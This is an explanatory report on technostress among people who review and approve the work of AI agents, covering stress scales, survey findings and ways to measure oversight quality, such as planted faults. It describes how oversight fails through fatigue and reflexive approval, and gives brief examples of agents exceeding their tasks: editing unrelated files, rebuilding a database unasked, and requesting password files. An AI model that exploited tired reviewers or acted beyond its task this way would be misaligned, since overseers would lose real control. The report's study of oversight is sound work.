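# Technostress and the quality of human oversight of AI agents

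## What reviewers of AI agents do and what technostress means

Technostress is stress that comes from using technology at work or having to adapt to it. Researchers have written about it since the 1980s, at first in relation to office computers. Overseeing AI agents is a new setting for it. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and acts through tools such as files, commands or web pages. Oversight means watching the agent's work and stepping in when it is wrong or harmful. People who do this work often call it draining, and in several studies they missed many faults. Whether the strain explains the missed faults is an open question that matters in practice to anyone who runs or audits such reviews.

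A developer might have three coding agents working on a web shop at 9:00 in the morning. One has just changed how the shop calculates refunds, which affects eleven files. She opens the diff, a display that marks every added and removed line, and starts with the most important file. At 9:10, the second agent asks permission to install a software package, then to read a configuration file that holds passwords, and then to contact an outside server. She approves the first request and answers the other two, but when she returns to the refunds she has lost her place. At 9:30 she notices that the third agent, which was supposed to make the search page faster, is rebuilding the database instead. She stops it, rewrites the instruction and restarts it. Meanwhile, the first agent has fixed the two mistakes she found but has also altered three files that had nothing wrong with them, so she reads the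 whole change again.

Two studies describe how developers review and correct the work of AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the three researchers also work. Interviewees described going through a change file by file, re-reading it after each fix, and restarting an agent when redirecting it midway did not work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers conducted in August and September 2026. Of these, 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and 65% had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction.

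Most people run fewer than three agents at once. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), an April poll of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 69% said they worked with a single agent. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which surveyed more than 15,000 people between May and July, found that 90% of professional developers use coding agents at work at least weekly. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the same respondents estimated that agents wrote about 47% of their code outright. The 47% is an average of people's guesses about their own work, sorted into broad bands, so it is only a rough estimate.

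### Output review, action approval and correction

The developer did three different jobs in that hour. Output review is checking what an agent has produced, such as the refund code or, in other trades, a report or a reply to a customer. Action approval is allowing or refusing a step that an agent asks to take. Correction is changing what the agent does next, as she did with the search page. Below, "reviewer" means any worker who does one or more of these jobs, whatever their title.

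The evidence suggests that carefully reviewing code and carefully reviewing permission requests are separate habits. A diff shows every line of code the agent changed, but a command can delete data, and a file read can expose a password, without changing the code. Wu and colleagues asked the same developers about both checks. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. These habits were self-reported. Still, an auditor who finds that a team reviews code thoroughly can infer little about how it answers permission requests.

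Correcting an agent's work creates more output to review. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed tried to prevent some of this extra work by listing things the agent must never delete, drafting a plan with it, and cutting large tasks into pieces small enough to test.

### Who can stop the agent, and when

The second agent had to wait for the developer's answer before it could install a package, whereas the third, when it went astray, would have carried on if she had looked away. Baum and Laux (2026) base a classification on this difference in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution. A person is "on the loop" if the process finishes by default but they can step in to prevent, change or override the result. Baum and Laux call the required approver a gate and the outside supervisor a switch.

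The test is causal, so it does not depend on how near the person sits or how much they do. An agent has a gate if it runs a command only after someone approves it, and a switch if it will run the command in thirty seconds unless somebody objects, even if the screen looks nearly the same. When a busy or tired reviewer stops paying attention, a gate holds up the work, which puts pressure on the reviewer to click, while a switch lets the work through. One person can work at both within the same hour, as the developer did. Moving someone from a gate to a switch does not make the job easy, because automation often leaves people with the harder part, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983.

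Oversight also differs in timing. A supervisor who checks live can stop a step before it takes effect, while one who reads the logs afterwards can only change what the agent does next. Baum and Laux still count a weekly check as live if the outputs wait for it before release. They add a third possibility, setting limits before the agent starts, which includes the developers' lists of forbidden deletions.

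In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied checking afterwards in a university statistics course. Over three months, eight tutors read the chat logs of an AI learning assistant that served 159 students, and each had to comment on at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor saw a misleading answer, the student had already read it, so the comments could only improve later answers. That may be tolerable for a tutoring assistant, but checking afterwards would be too late to stop a coding agent from deleting a customer database.

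It is unclear how often people watch agents as they work. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely did. A year later, 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed. Practice may have changed, or "watch" may cover anything from reading each step to glancing at a second screen. Only 20% of these respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did, so for many of them the permission prompt may be the only time anyone looks at an action.

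A reviewer who approves every request, whatever it contains, has no effect on which actions the agent takes. Each action requires the reviewer's click, but the agent does exactly what it would have done without a reviewer, a few seconds later. For this reason, Baum and Laux hold that a person who must click "approve" for each decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but oversees nothing. They define an overseer as someone who is prepared for the task and in a position to monitor consciously and to intervene, so that the risk falls substantially. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, arrive at similar conditions from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Overseers must know what the system can do, see its actions, have control over its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time.

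Baum and Laux go further and reserve the word "oversight" for the switch. That is a choice of definition, and on any ordinary view somebody who reads every request and refuses the bad ones is doing both jobs. Their point about the law is harder to dismiss. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a person who merely clicks to approve might satisfy that wording. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, but a record full of approvals does not show whether they did.

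### Where the idea of technostress comes from

The word "technostress" goes back to Craig Brod, an American psychotherapist. Brod (1982) described it in *Managing Technostress*, an article about employees who refused to join the computer revolution, and recommended understanding and proper training. In a 1984 book, Brod called technostress "a modern disease of adaptation" and traced it to an inability to cope with new technologies in a healthy way. Thornburg (1984), in the computer magazine column *Technostress*, reported that Brod had seen it in patients, and predicted that Brod's book would cause stress in many computer-literate readers.

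The definition has aged badly in one respect, because it puts the fault in the person, as a disease does. In *Managing Technostress in UK Libraries*, a 1999 guide in Ariadne, Stephen Harper thought the word "disease" might be spurious and kept only the second half of the definition. He also insisted on separating objective pressure from subjective stress, because many busy employees are not stressed and some employees are stressed without being busy. Harper quotes an earlier critic who complained that writers on libraries had asserted technostress without proving it.

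Later researchers shifted attention from the people who suffer technostress to their working conditions, and made technostress measurable. Ragu-Nathan, Tarafdar and colleagues (2008), in *The consequences of technostress for end users in organizations*, developed a questionnaire and tested it on 608 users of workplace technology. They identified five factors that produce the stress, which they called "technostress creators", and found that people who reported more of them were less satisfied with their jobs. de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Technostress in the Age of AI*, applied these to software work and collected written answers from 121 professionals in 26 countries. Most of the examples below come from those answers.

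| Technostress creator | What it means | Example from review work |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Technology pushes people to work more or faster | Checking code that looks right but contains subtle errors takes longer than writing it, and the manager has already shortened the deadline |
| Invasion | Work reaches into private life through constant connection | An agent left running overnight sends an approval request to the reviewer's phone at eleven in the evening |
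| Complexity | People feel that their skills fall short and need extra time and effort to understand the technology | A reviewer has to answer for code without a deep understanding of it, having written none of it |
| Insecurity | People fear losing their job to the technology, or to someone who knows it better | A developer who now mostly checks agents' work wonders how many such checkers the firm will keep |
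| Uncertainty | The technology keeps changing and people must keep adapting | New tools and features arrive every week, and the reviewer has to relearn where the agent tends to go wrong |

The late-evening request is an invented case. de Souza Santos and colleagues found signs of the other four technostress creators in participants' answers but none of invasion, though their analysis is preliminary and the sample is not representative. Some of the overload came more from managers than from the tools. One participant said of the bosses, "they're giving me more work to do in less time". Thirteen of the 121 participants reported no difficulty or said that AI had made their work easier.

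### Source, appraisal and strain

In everyday speech, "stress" can mean an agent's forty permission requests, the reviewer's feeling that forty is too many, or the headache that follows. Research on technostress separates these, following a model by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman. *The Technostress Trifecta*, a review of the field, describes a process that starts with a condition of the technology, in this case a tool that interrupts its user with requests. The person then judges how much the condition demands (primary appraisal). *Digital Detox* explains that no stress follows if the person judges the situation irrelevant, harmless or even welcome. If they find it taxing, it becomes a stressor, and they consider what they can do about it (secondary appraisal). They then cope in some way, and the effects on them that follow, such as fatigue, exhaustion or anxiety, are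 called strain.

The five creators therefore describe how people experience a tool's demands, although their names suggest the demands themselves. For example, a log can show that a tool sends forty requests an hour, but researchers need a questionnaire to find out whether a reviewer feels overloaded by them. A colleague with the authority to switch off half of the requests may not feel that way. *The Technostress Trifecta* also argues that some demands motivate people and improve their work. A heavy review queue is thus likely to cause stress, but it doesn't prove that a reviewer is stressed.

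A reviewer's way of coping with stress may itself be poor scrutiny. *The Technostress Trifecta* cites earlier studies in which employees who found security rules stressful responded by no longer engaging with what the rules required. A reviewer who starts approving requests without reading them might be doing the same. If so, scrutiny could drop well before anybody feels exhausted, and a manager who waits for signs of burnout would notice late. This is an inference from security rules, such as password policies, to AI agents, and it needs to be tested separately.

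### The chain from review work to missed faults

The suspicion that stress explains missed faults combines three claims: review work causes stress, stress lowers scrutiny, and lower scrutiny lets faults through. Any one of these can be true even if another is false.

A reviewer may end the day drained and still have read every line, so strain does not always reduce scrutiny. A relaxed reviewer may also become less careful, for instance because the agent has made no mistake for a month. Careless approval does harm only if the item was faulty and no later test or colleague stops it. Reviewers can also miss faults when they read closely. About half of the developers (51%) in the survey by Wu and colleagues said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and a lighter workload might change little for them.

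Each link therefore needs its own evidence. Testing the first requires measuring stress and strain under different amounts and kinds of review. Testing the second requires recording how closely people look as their stress varies and other conditions stay the same. Testing the third requires knowing which items were faulty and counting the share that reviewers caught. Wu and colleagues provide some evidence on the first two links. In their survey, developers who found supervision more demanding also tended to report less satisfaction and more self-doubt, and some of those demands were associated with approving code they did not fully understand. But all the answers come from one questionnaire, filled in once, so they cannot show which came first, and the survey did not count missed faults. Few studies follow the same reviewers through all three links. Most conclusions about the whole chain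 come from combining separate studies, often of different people doing different work.

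## Measuring technostress in reviewers and what it predicts

Testing whether review work wears people down requires a measure of stress that is separate from the length of the queue. The usual one is the Technostress Creators Scale, a questionnaire of 23 statements about five sources of stress, called creators. Overload, complexity and insecurity have five statements each, and invasion and uncertainty have four each. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In *The Impact of Technostress on Role Stress and Productivity*, Tarafdar, Tu and colleagues (2007) used the five creators in a survey of technology users in 223 organisations. Ragu-Nathan and colleagues published their own test a year later.

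The scale does not measure strain, which needs separate questions. Its scores also change too slowly to show how technostress varies over a working day. Kot (2022), in *Psychometric Properties of the Polish Adaptation of Technostress Creators and Technostress Inhibitors*, had 123 people complete a Polish version twice, two weeks apart, and found their scores highly stable. That stability is useful for comparing one quarter with the next, but to track changes within a day, a team needs a workload rating after a review session and a short fatigue rating during the shift.

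### Rewording the questionnaire for review work

The original statements mention "this technology" or "new technologies", which a reviewer could take to mean the agent, the review screen or the video-call software. Salazar-Concha, Ficapal-Cusí and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem in *Validation of the Spanish version of the Technostress Creators Scale*. They interviewed six users before giving the scale to 1,047 Chilean professionals, and those users asked for a more specific term because "technology" might include machinery. De Souza Santos and colleagues changed the statements to refer to AI and software development, then tried them out with three professionals.

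Even "AI" is too broad a term in questions for reviewers. A developer may enjoy having an agent write code and dread reading the result. A question about AI in general would blend the two feelings, so it is better to name the task. The versions on the right below are unvalidated illustrations.

| Creator | Original statement | Possible version for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | "I am forced by this technology to do more work than I can handle" | I have to check more of the agent's work than I can handle |
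| Invasion | "I feel my personal life is being invaded by this technology" | Requests from agents invade my personal life |
| Complexity | "I need a long time to understand and use new technologies" | I need a long time to understand what the agent did |
| Insecurity | "I feel constant threat to my job security due to new technologies" | I feel a constant threat to my job because of the agents I check |
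| Uncertainty | "There are constant changes in computer software in our organization" | There are constant changes in the agents I check |

Including a statement such as "I have so much to check that I skip some of it" would ruin the questionnaire for its purpose, because it mixes stress with scrutiny. Anyone who agreed would score high on stress and also admit to poor checking, so the two would be correlated in the results even if they were unrelated in practice.

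Some of the original statements are also questionable measures of stress. In the Chilean data, "I am forced by this technology to work much faster" was only weakly related to the other overload statements. Salazar-Concha and colleagues suspect that people read it as a benefit, because technology helped them manage their time. Reviewers who like clearing a queue quickly might read it the same way. The uncertainty statements mostly describe facts, so a person can agree that the software changes constantly without minding it.

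Earlier tests of the scale no longer fully apply once its wording changes. At a minimum, a team should check that people who agree with one statement in a group still tend to agree with the others. The usual statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer all the statements in a group alike. Kot's Polish version reached 0.82 to 0.95. A team of eight reviewers is too small for this check and would do better to use wording already tested on a few hundred people.

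### Scoring one reviewer

Marta is an invented reviewer at an insurance company. An agent drafts replies to customers' claims, and she checks about ninety a day before they go out. Her score for each technostress creator is the average of her ratings. The comparison figures come from the American respondents of Tarafdar and colleagues. The last column gives Marta's distance from their average in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread.

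| Creator | Marta's ratings | Her score | US average, 2007 (standard deviation) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | 4, 5, 4, 3, 4 | 4.0 | 2.97 (1.00) | +1.0 |
| Invasion | 2, not applicable, 1, 2 | 1.7 | 1.91 (0.77) | −0.3 |
| Complexity | 3, 2, 3, 2, 2 | 2.4 | 2.54 (0.83) | −0.2 |
| Insecurity | 4, 4, 2, 1, 3 | 2.8 | 2.00 (0.71) | +1.1 |
| Uncertainty | 4, 4, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 3.15 (0.80) | +0.8 |

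Few people in the American sample felt their jobs were at risk, so Marta's insecurity score of 2.8 is further above their average than her overload score is. The insecurity score is easier to overlook because it is below the middle of the scale.

The comparison is only a rough guide, because the American figures are almost twenty years old and averages vary widely between samples. Salazar-Concha and colleagues list average invasion scores of 1.65 in a Brazilian study and 3.17 in a Chinese one. Comparing Marta with colleagues who do the same work, or with herself six months earlier, is more useful.

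A single total would hide most of this. The average of all her ratings is 3.0, exactly the midpoint, so she would seem to have no serious problem. Salazar-Concha and colleagues also found that five separate scores fitted their data better than one overall level of technostress. Uncertainty was only loosely related to the other four.

The invasion row has a smaller problem. The statement about staying in touch with work during holidays does not apply to Marta, because her employer blocks access from home. Kot's version codes such an answer as 0 but still divides by all four statements, which would give Marta 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. This scores "does not apply" as less stress than "strongly disagree". It is safer to leave the statement out of both the sum and the count, which gives 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7.

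#### Workload after a session

After two hours of checking, Marta fills in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a workload scale that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. She rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and her own performance. For performance, 0 means perfect and 100 means failure, so a higher number is worse for all six.

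She gives 80 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 75 for time pressure, 70 for effort, 55 for frustration and 40 for performance. The plain average is 55. In the original method, she would also choose which item in each of the fifteen possible pairs contributed more to her workload. If she picked mental demand five times, time pressure four times, effort three times, frustration twice, performance once and physical demand never, her weighted score would be about 71. Researchers use both methods, but a team that switched from the plain average to the weighted score would see her score rise by 16 points even though her work had not changed.

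The performance rating is Marta's opinion of her own checking, and she cannot know about the faults she overlooked. A team studying whether workload is associated with missed faults should therefore report that rating separately.

#### Fatigue during the shift

A fatigue rating must be short enough that answering it doesn't tire the reviewer further. Samn and Perelli's seven-point scale, devised for aircrew in the early 1980s, takes a few seconds to complete and runs from 1 (fully alert) to 7 (completely exhausted). Marta rates her fatigue as 2 at 9:00, 3 at 11:00, 4 at 14:00 and 5 at 16:30.

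The rating times should be fixed in advance, since a busy reviewer who chose her own would probably skip the worst moments. A morning rating is also needed, because if Marta had slept badly and already rated herself 4, a 5 in the afternoon would show little about the effect of her work. Most people are more tired at half past four than at nine whatever they have been doing, so the rise from 2 to 5 can be attributed to review work only if it is smaller on days when Marta does something else.

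### When people welcome the demands

*Positioning Technostress in the JD-R Model Perspective*, a systematic review, distinguishes techno-distress, the harmful stress people feel when they see a system as a threat, from techno-eustress, the positive stress they feel when they find it stimulating or exciting. All five technostress creators fall under techno-distress. Marta's table therefore cannot show whether she also enjoys the work, and a colleague with low scores on all five might be absorbed in the job or bored by it.

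The pleasant, stimulating kind of technostress has to be measured with different statements. In a later paper, Tarafdar et al. developed a scale for four ways in which information systems challenge and motivate people to improve their work. A team without room for another questionnaire could add one or two statements of its own, such as "Difficult cases make me better at my job".

The distinction affects how to read a workload score. A mental demand score of 80 could come from a satisfying puzzle or from forty near-identical replies that each need close reading. The frustration rating helps tell these apart. Reviewers on the same team may also differ in how stress affects them. When de Souza Santos and colleagues asked participants about their careers, 55 said they felt insecure about whether those careers would last, and 29 saw AI as an opportunity. If stress lowers scrutiny in people like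 the 55 but has no effect on it or improves it in people like the 29, a team average could show no effect.

### How stress could lead to poorer checking

Two theories connect stress with worse work, and they lead to different expectations about when a reviewer's scrutiny would fall.

Coping is the last step in Lazarus and Folkman's model of stress. Some coping tackles the problem, and some makes the person feel better about it. Say that at four o'clock Marta has thirty replies left to review and an hour to go. She could ask for a later deadline, or read the replies that promise money closely and skim the others. Both are attempts to tackle the problem, although skimming still lets some faults through. Or she could tell herself that the agent is usually right, that customers will complain if it isn't, and that nobody could read ninety replies properly anyway. She could then approve all thirty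 without feeling guilty.

The closest study of such excuses in organisations is about computer security. D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss (2014), in *Understanding employee responses to stressful information security requirements*, surveyed 539 employees about the stress of complying with their employers' security rules. They adapted three of the five technostress creators (overload, complexity and uncertainty) and measured moral disengagement, the use of reasons that make breaking a rule seem acceptable. Employees under more of this stress tended to find such reasons more convincing, and those who did were more inclined to break the rules.

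A check on an agent is like a security rule in some ways. It slows down the work that the employee gets praised for, its benefit is invisible when nothing goes wrong, and skipping it usually has no consequences for the employee. This description fits the developer who clicks through permission requests to get back to her code better than it fits Marta, for whom checking is the whole job. The study also concerns deliberate violations, and it measured what people were inclined to do, not what they did. A reviewer who reads every line and still misses the fault has broken no rule and needs no excuse. The study therefore supports a link from stress to skipped checks but gives no evidence about checks done badly.

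The other theory is the Job Demands-Resources model, which Evangelia Demerouti, Arnold Bakker and colleagues introduced in 2001. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort, such as Marta's ninety replies. Resources are whatever helps people reach their goals, cope with the demands or develop, such as a colleague to consult or the authority to send a bad draft back. Heavy demands gradually exhaust people and so make their work worse, while plentiful resources improve it by making people more engaged. Resources can also reduce the effect of demands, so two reviewers with ninety replies each may fare quite differently.

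The original questionnaire measures some of these resources. Alongside its 23 statements about creators, it has 13 about "technostress inhibitors", the ways an organisation helps people with technology. These cover help with learning, technical support, and whether the organisation involves users in decisions about new systems. A manager who measures only the creators learns how stressed people are but little about what might help.

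If excuses are the main cause of poor checking, scrutiny should drop as early as the first overloaded afternoon and recover when the queue clears, whereas exhaustion should reduce it over weeks and keep it low even on a quiet morning. Both could happen to the same person. Regular ratings of workload and fatigue would help tell the two causes apart, provided that someone also records how well the reviewer checks.

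### Technostress and job performance

Researchers have studied how technostress relates to general job performance far more than how it relates to checking work. Tarafdar and colleagues found that people with more technostress were less productive, but they measured technostress and productivity in the same survey of users. The early evidence was also thin. A systematic review, *How Are Techno-Stressors Associated with Mental Health and Work Outcomes?*, found only five studies of productivity or performance, with fairly low quality scores. In three of the five, every stressor was associated with lower productivity.

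*Understanding the effects of specific techno-stressors on strain and job performance* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2023) pooled 67 studies of more than 63,100 employees and found that technostress creators differ in the harm they do. Complexity and insecurity stood out as predictors of both strain and job performance, while uncertainty had no effect on performance. The effects on performance also varied with employees' gender, education and employment status.

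Estimates of technostress's effects vary widely between studies. Some report coefficients as large as −0.7, others less than −0.1 in size, and a few found effects in the opposite direction. Effects on how people feel are generally stronger than effects on what they do. If the coefficients are treated as correlations, and stress and performance both follow a bell curve, then at −0.7 about 75 of every 100 people with above-average stress would perform below average. At −0.2, about 56 would, compared with 50 if stress and performance were unrelated. An effect of −0.2 could matter across a company with thousands of reviewers, but stress scores would be useless for identifying which of them are checking badly.

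Yuan and colleagues' ranking fits poorly with the common view that the harm comes from the amount of review. If the ranking also held for reviewers, Marta's manager should worry more about her fear for her job than about her overload score of 4.0, and how hard the replies are to judge would matter more than how many there are.

The result for complexity is doubtful, though, because one of the statements in that group is "I do not know enough about this technology to handle my job satisfactorily". Someone who agrees with it has more or less reported poor performance already. Lack of skill could also cause both the feeling of complexity and the poor work, with stress contributing little. The cause matters in practice because an unskilled reviewer needs training, while a stressed one may need a smaller queue.

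### Surveys of people who work with AI

Most research on AI technostress uses one-time questionnaires. Some studies cited by de Souza Santos and colleagues link technostress to anxiety, depression and lower quality of life. Others found that demands from AI can support learning and engagement when people see them as a challenge.

de Souza Santos and colleagues' own study is more informative about what review work is like. In answer to a question about difficult or stressful experiences with AI, 63 of the 121 participants described software that had become harder to understand, control or maintain, and 59 described extra work. Another 29 answers fell under a theme that combined strain with the effort of keeping up with the tools, and 10 concerned changed expectations and relations at work. The 13 participants who reported no difficulty made up a group of their own. One answer could count under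 several themes, so the numbers add up to more than 121.

When asked how AI had changed their technical work, 58 participants described a shift from writing software to verifying and correcting it. One said that reviewing and debugging AI-generated code was often "more mentally exhausting than writing it from scratch". Another 22 felt they had lost ownership or control of work they were still responsible for. This is good evidence that checking can be stressful in software work.

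The counts cannot show how common the stress is. The researchers asked people to describe an experience, "if any", that made their job harder, more frustrating, overwhelming or stressful. This wording prompts people to recall difficulties, and someone who had one bad afternoon all year could answer truthfully by describing it. Most participants (102 of 121) came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and 16 came from one South American company. Still, about twice as many people described extra work as described anything in the theme that included strain.

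The participants also rated statements about technostress, exhaustion, confidence and the quality of their work. de Souza Santos and colleagues have not yet published these ratings, and they plan to enlarge the sample by about 75% first. Their statistical model should show whether people with more technostress are also more exhausted and less satisfied with their work. It will not show whether these people miss more faults, because participants rate the quality of their own work.

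#### The "brain fry" survey

The most widely reported figures come from *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, a March 2026 Harvard Business Review article by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). BCG surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. According to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), people whose work with AI needed more oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. These differences are modest and consistent with review work being tiring.

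Rogelberg gives reading and interpreting text from a language model as an example of high oversight, and contrasts it with letting an agent complete administrative tasks. The figures therefore apply to reviewing output, and may not apply to someone who approves an agent's actions all day.

Researchers measured "brain fry" with a single yes-or-no question, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). They asked workers who used AI whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from excessive use of, interaction with or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity", and 14% said yes. This figure is separate from the 14% for mental effort.

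To answer yes to this question, respondents must remember being mentally tired, decide that AI caused it and judge that their use was excessive. They have no way to report whether the tiredness came from using the tools or checking them. The question also covers any time in the past, so a yes could mean one bad day or months of exhaustion. A fatigue rating during the shift avoids these problems, since Marta only has to say how tired she is now, and the researcher can look up what she was doing.

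The people who said yes also reported worse outcomes. UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026) gives increases of 11% in minor errors and 39% in major ones, and The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports 33% more decision fatigue. Of those who said yes, 34% intended to leave their jobs, compared with 25% of the others. The 39% is a relative figure, so its practical importance depends on how often unaffected workers make major errors. If they made ten a year, affected workers would make about fourteen, but if they made one every five years, few managers would notice the difference.

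Brain fry also varied by department. By The Decoder's account, 26% of marketing staff reported it but only 6% of people in legal departments, who spend much of their time checking documents. Perhaps lawyers used AI less, or perhaps careful reading is less tiring for people trained to do it. Either way, the figures are evidence against the idea that checking inevitably overwhelms people. Self-reported productivity rose with the number of AI tools people used at once, up to three, and fell among those who used four or more. This doesn't show that three is a safe limit, because people who used more tools may have had different jobs.

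Gabriella Kellerman, who co-authored the survey, told UNLEASH that people with brain fry did not have burnout, which is emotional and physical exhaustion from work. People who used AI to take over repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower, according to The Decoder. An employer who relies on an annual burnout survey could therefore see the results improve while reviewers were struggling to think clearly.

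Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a 200-person US technology firm, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. AI tools increased employees' workload, and more burnout followed. This strengthens the case that AI can add to stress at work, but the study covered only one firm and looked at AI use in general.

### Reported errors and missed faults

The errors reported in the BCG survey are the closest this research comes to measuring missed faults, but they are a poor substitute because respondents can report only errors that they or somebody else later discovered. If Marta approves a reply that states the wrong deadline for an appeal, and no customer complains, she will truthfully report no error.

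The bias could run in either direction. A tired reviewer might overlook more faults and so report fewer errors than she made. An anxious one might recheck her old decisions, find mistakes that a calmer colleague would never discover, and report more. Stress could therefore be associated with more reported errors even if stressed reviewers miss no more faults than anyone else.

The BCG survey also counted errors of every kind. A worker might have been thinking of a missed meeting, a wrong figure in a presentation or an email to the wrong client. None of these involves missing an agent's error, and a person could easily become more prone to one kind of mistake but not the other.

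Like Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, the BCG survey doesn't establish the order of events. Someone who has just let a costly mistake through may feel exhausted because of it. A badly run project could also cause both the exhaustion and the mistakes. Surveying the same people again a few months later would help, because if stress rose before errors did, the timing would at least be consistent with stress causing the errors.

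Measuring stress and errors with the same questionnaire can create a false correlation between them, because people in a bad mood tend to rate everything worse and some people agree with most statements. Researchers call this shared-method bias. Kot's results may contain an example. Employees with good technical support should presumably report less technostress, yet every correlation between the scales, including those between stress and support, was positive, from 0.20 to 0.67. Heavy users of technology might encounter more stress and more support. But a habit of agreeing would produce the same pattern, and so would coding "not applicable" as 0 throughout. A correlation of 0.2 between stress and self-reported errors could arise in the same way.

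The Decoder points out that BCG advises companies on introducing AI. A firm that sells such advice has an interest in finding a problem that better planning would solve, and in giving it a catchy name. That interest is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, and some of the recommendations, such as capping the number of agents per person, would hardly increase AI use. The survey's reliance on self-reported errors is a more serious weakness, and it would be just as serious in a university survey.

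These surveys give their strongest evidence for the link between review work and strain. The evidence linking stress to scrutiny is less direct. D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss offer a parallel from research on security rules, and the pooled studies measure general job performance. None of these studies counted the faults that stressed reviewers let through.

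## Measuring how well people oversee agents

An organisation's own records rarely show how many faults its reviewers let through. Most tools log how often reviewers approve and how long they take, and some teams also ask reviewers how sure they are. These figures are easy to collect, but they don't show whether the oversight works.

The best-known approval figure comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this high rate suggests that many users click by reflex. They may, but 97% would also be the right approval rate if 97% of the requests were sound. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses those 30 and a reviewer who refuses 30 at random both approve 97%, but the second reviewer stops only about one dangerous request.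 Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. That is a weak comparison, since people often reject a plan simply because they prefer a different one.

A change in how often reviewers disagree with an agent is just as ambiguous. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree less often as they tire. A drop in disagreement might come from fatigue, but it could also mean that the agent has improved.

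Review time is somewhat more informative. A very short review is good evidence that no real check took place, since nobody can read a four-hundred-line diff in five seconds, but a long review is weaker evidence that one did. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks in which a coding agent sometimes introduced a defect that the visible checks did not reveal. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect, so requiring longer reviews might achieve little. Participants' confidence did not track whether they had caught the defect.

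Auditors often use checklists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of possible checklist items, such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has had adequate training. A team could satisfy every item and still fail to catch any bad outputs. Auditors can instead test whether overseers detect them, but this takes time and expertise, and the results from one workplace may not hold in another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluating oversight as one of the field's open problems.

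### Catches and false alarms

The catch rate is the share of faulty items that a reviewer stops or corrects. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects.

Both rates are necessary, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on designing tests of how well people work with AI, points out that scoring only the catches rewards suspicion. Its tests therefore include true but surprising statements alongside the errors, and candidates have to leave the true ones alone.

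In everyday work, nobody knows which items are faulty, so nobody can calculate a catch rate. Evaluators can get around this by adding known errors, called planted faults, to the review stream and checking whether reviewers stop them.

### Planting known faults

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners this way. Software projects an image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was a projection. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners' scores on projected threats predicted how well they detected real prohibited items in nearly 1,200 covert tests. This is good evidence that planted faults can measure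 real detection, although an earlier study found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in the output of AI agents too. Marta's ninety insurance replies a day show what that would involve.

Her team should take the faults from real mistakes, such as those in replies that led to complaints and drafts that colleagues sent back. These might include a wrong appeal deadline, a payment figure from another customer's file, or a promise that the policy does not cover. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), which tested automated checks on scientific code, took 11 of its planted errors from objections raised during real analyses. Someone other than the writer of each fault should confirm that it is a fault.

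Next, the team decides how often to plant test replies. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied planted threats in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, Marta would see two or three planted replies a day. A higher rate gives results sooner but makes her working day less like the one the team wants to measure.

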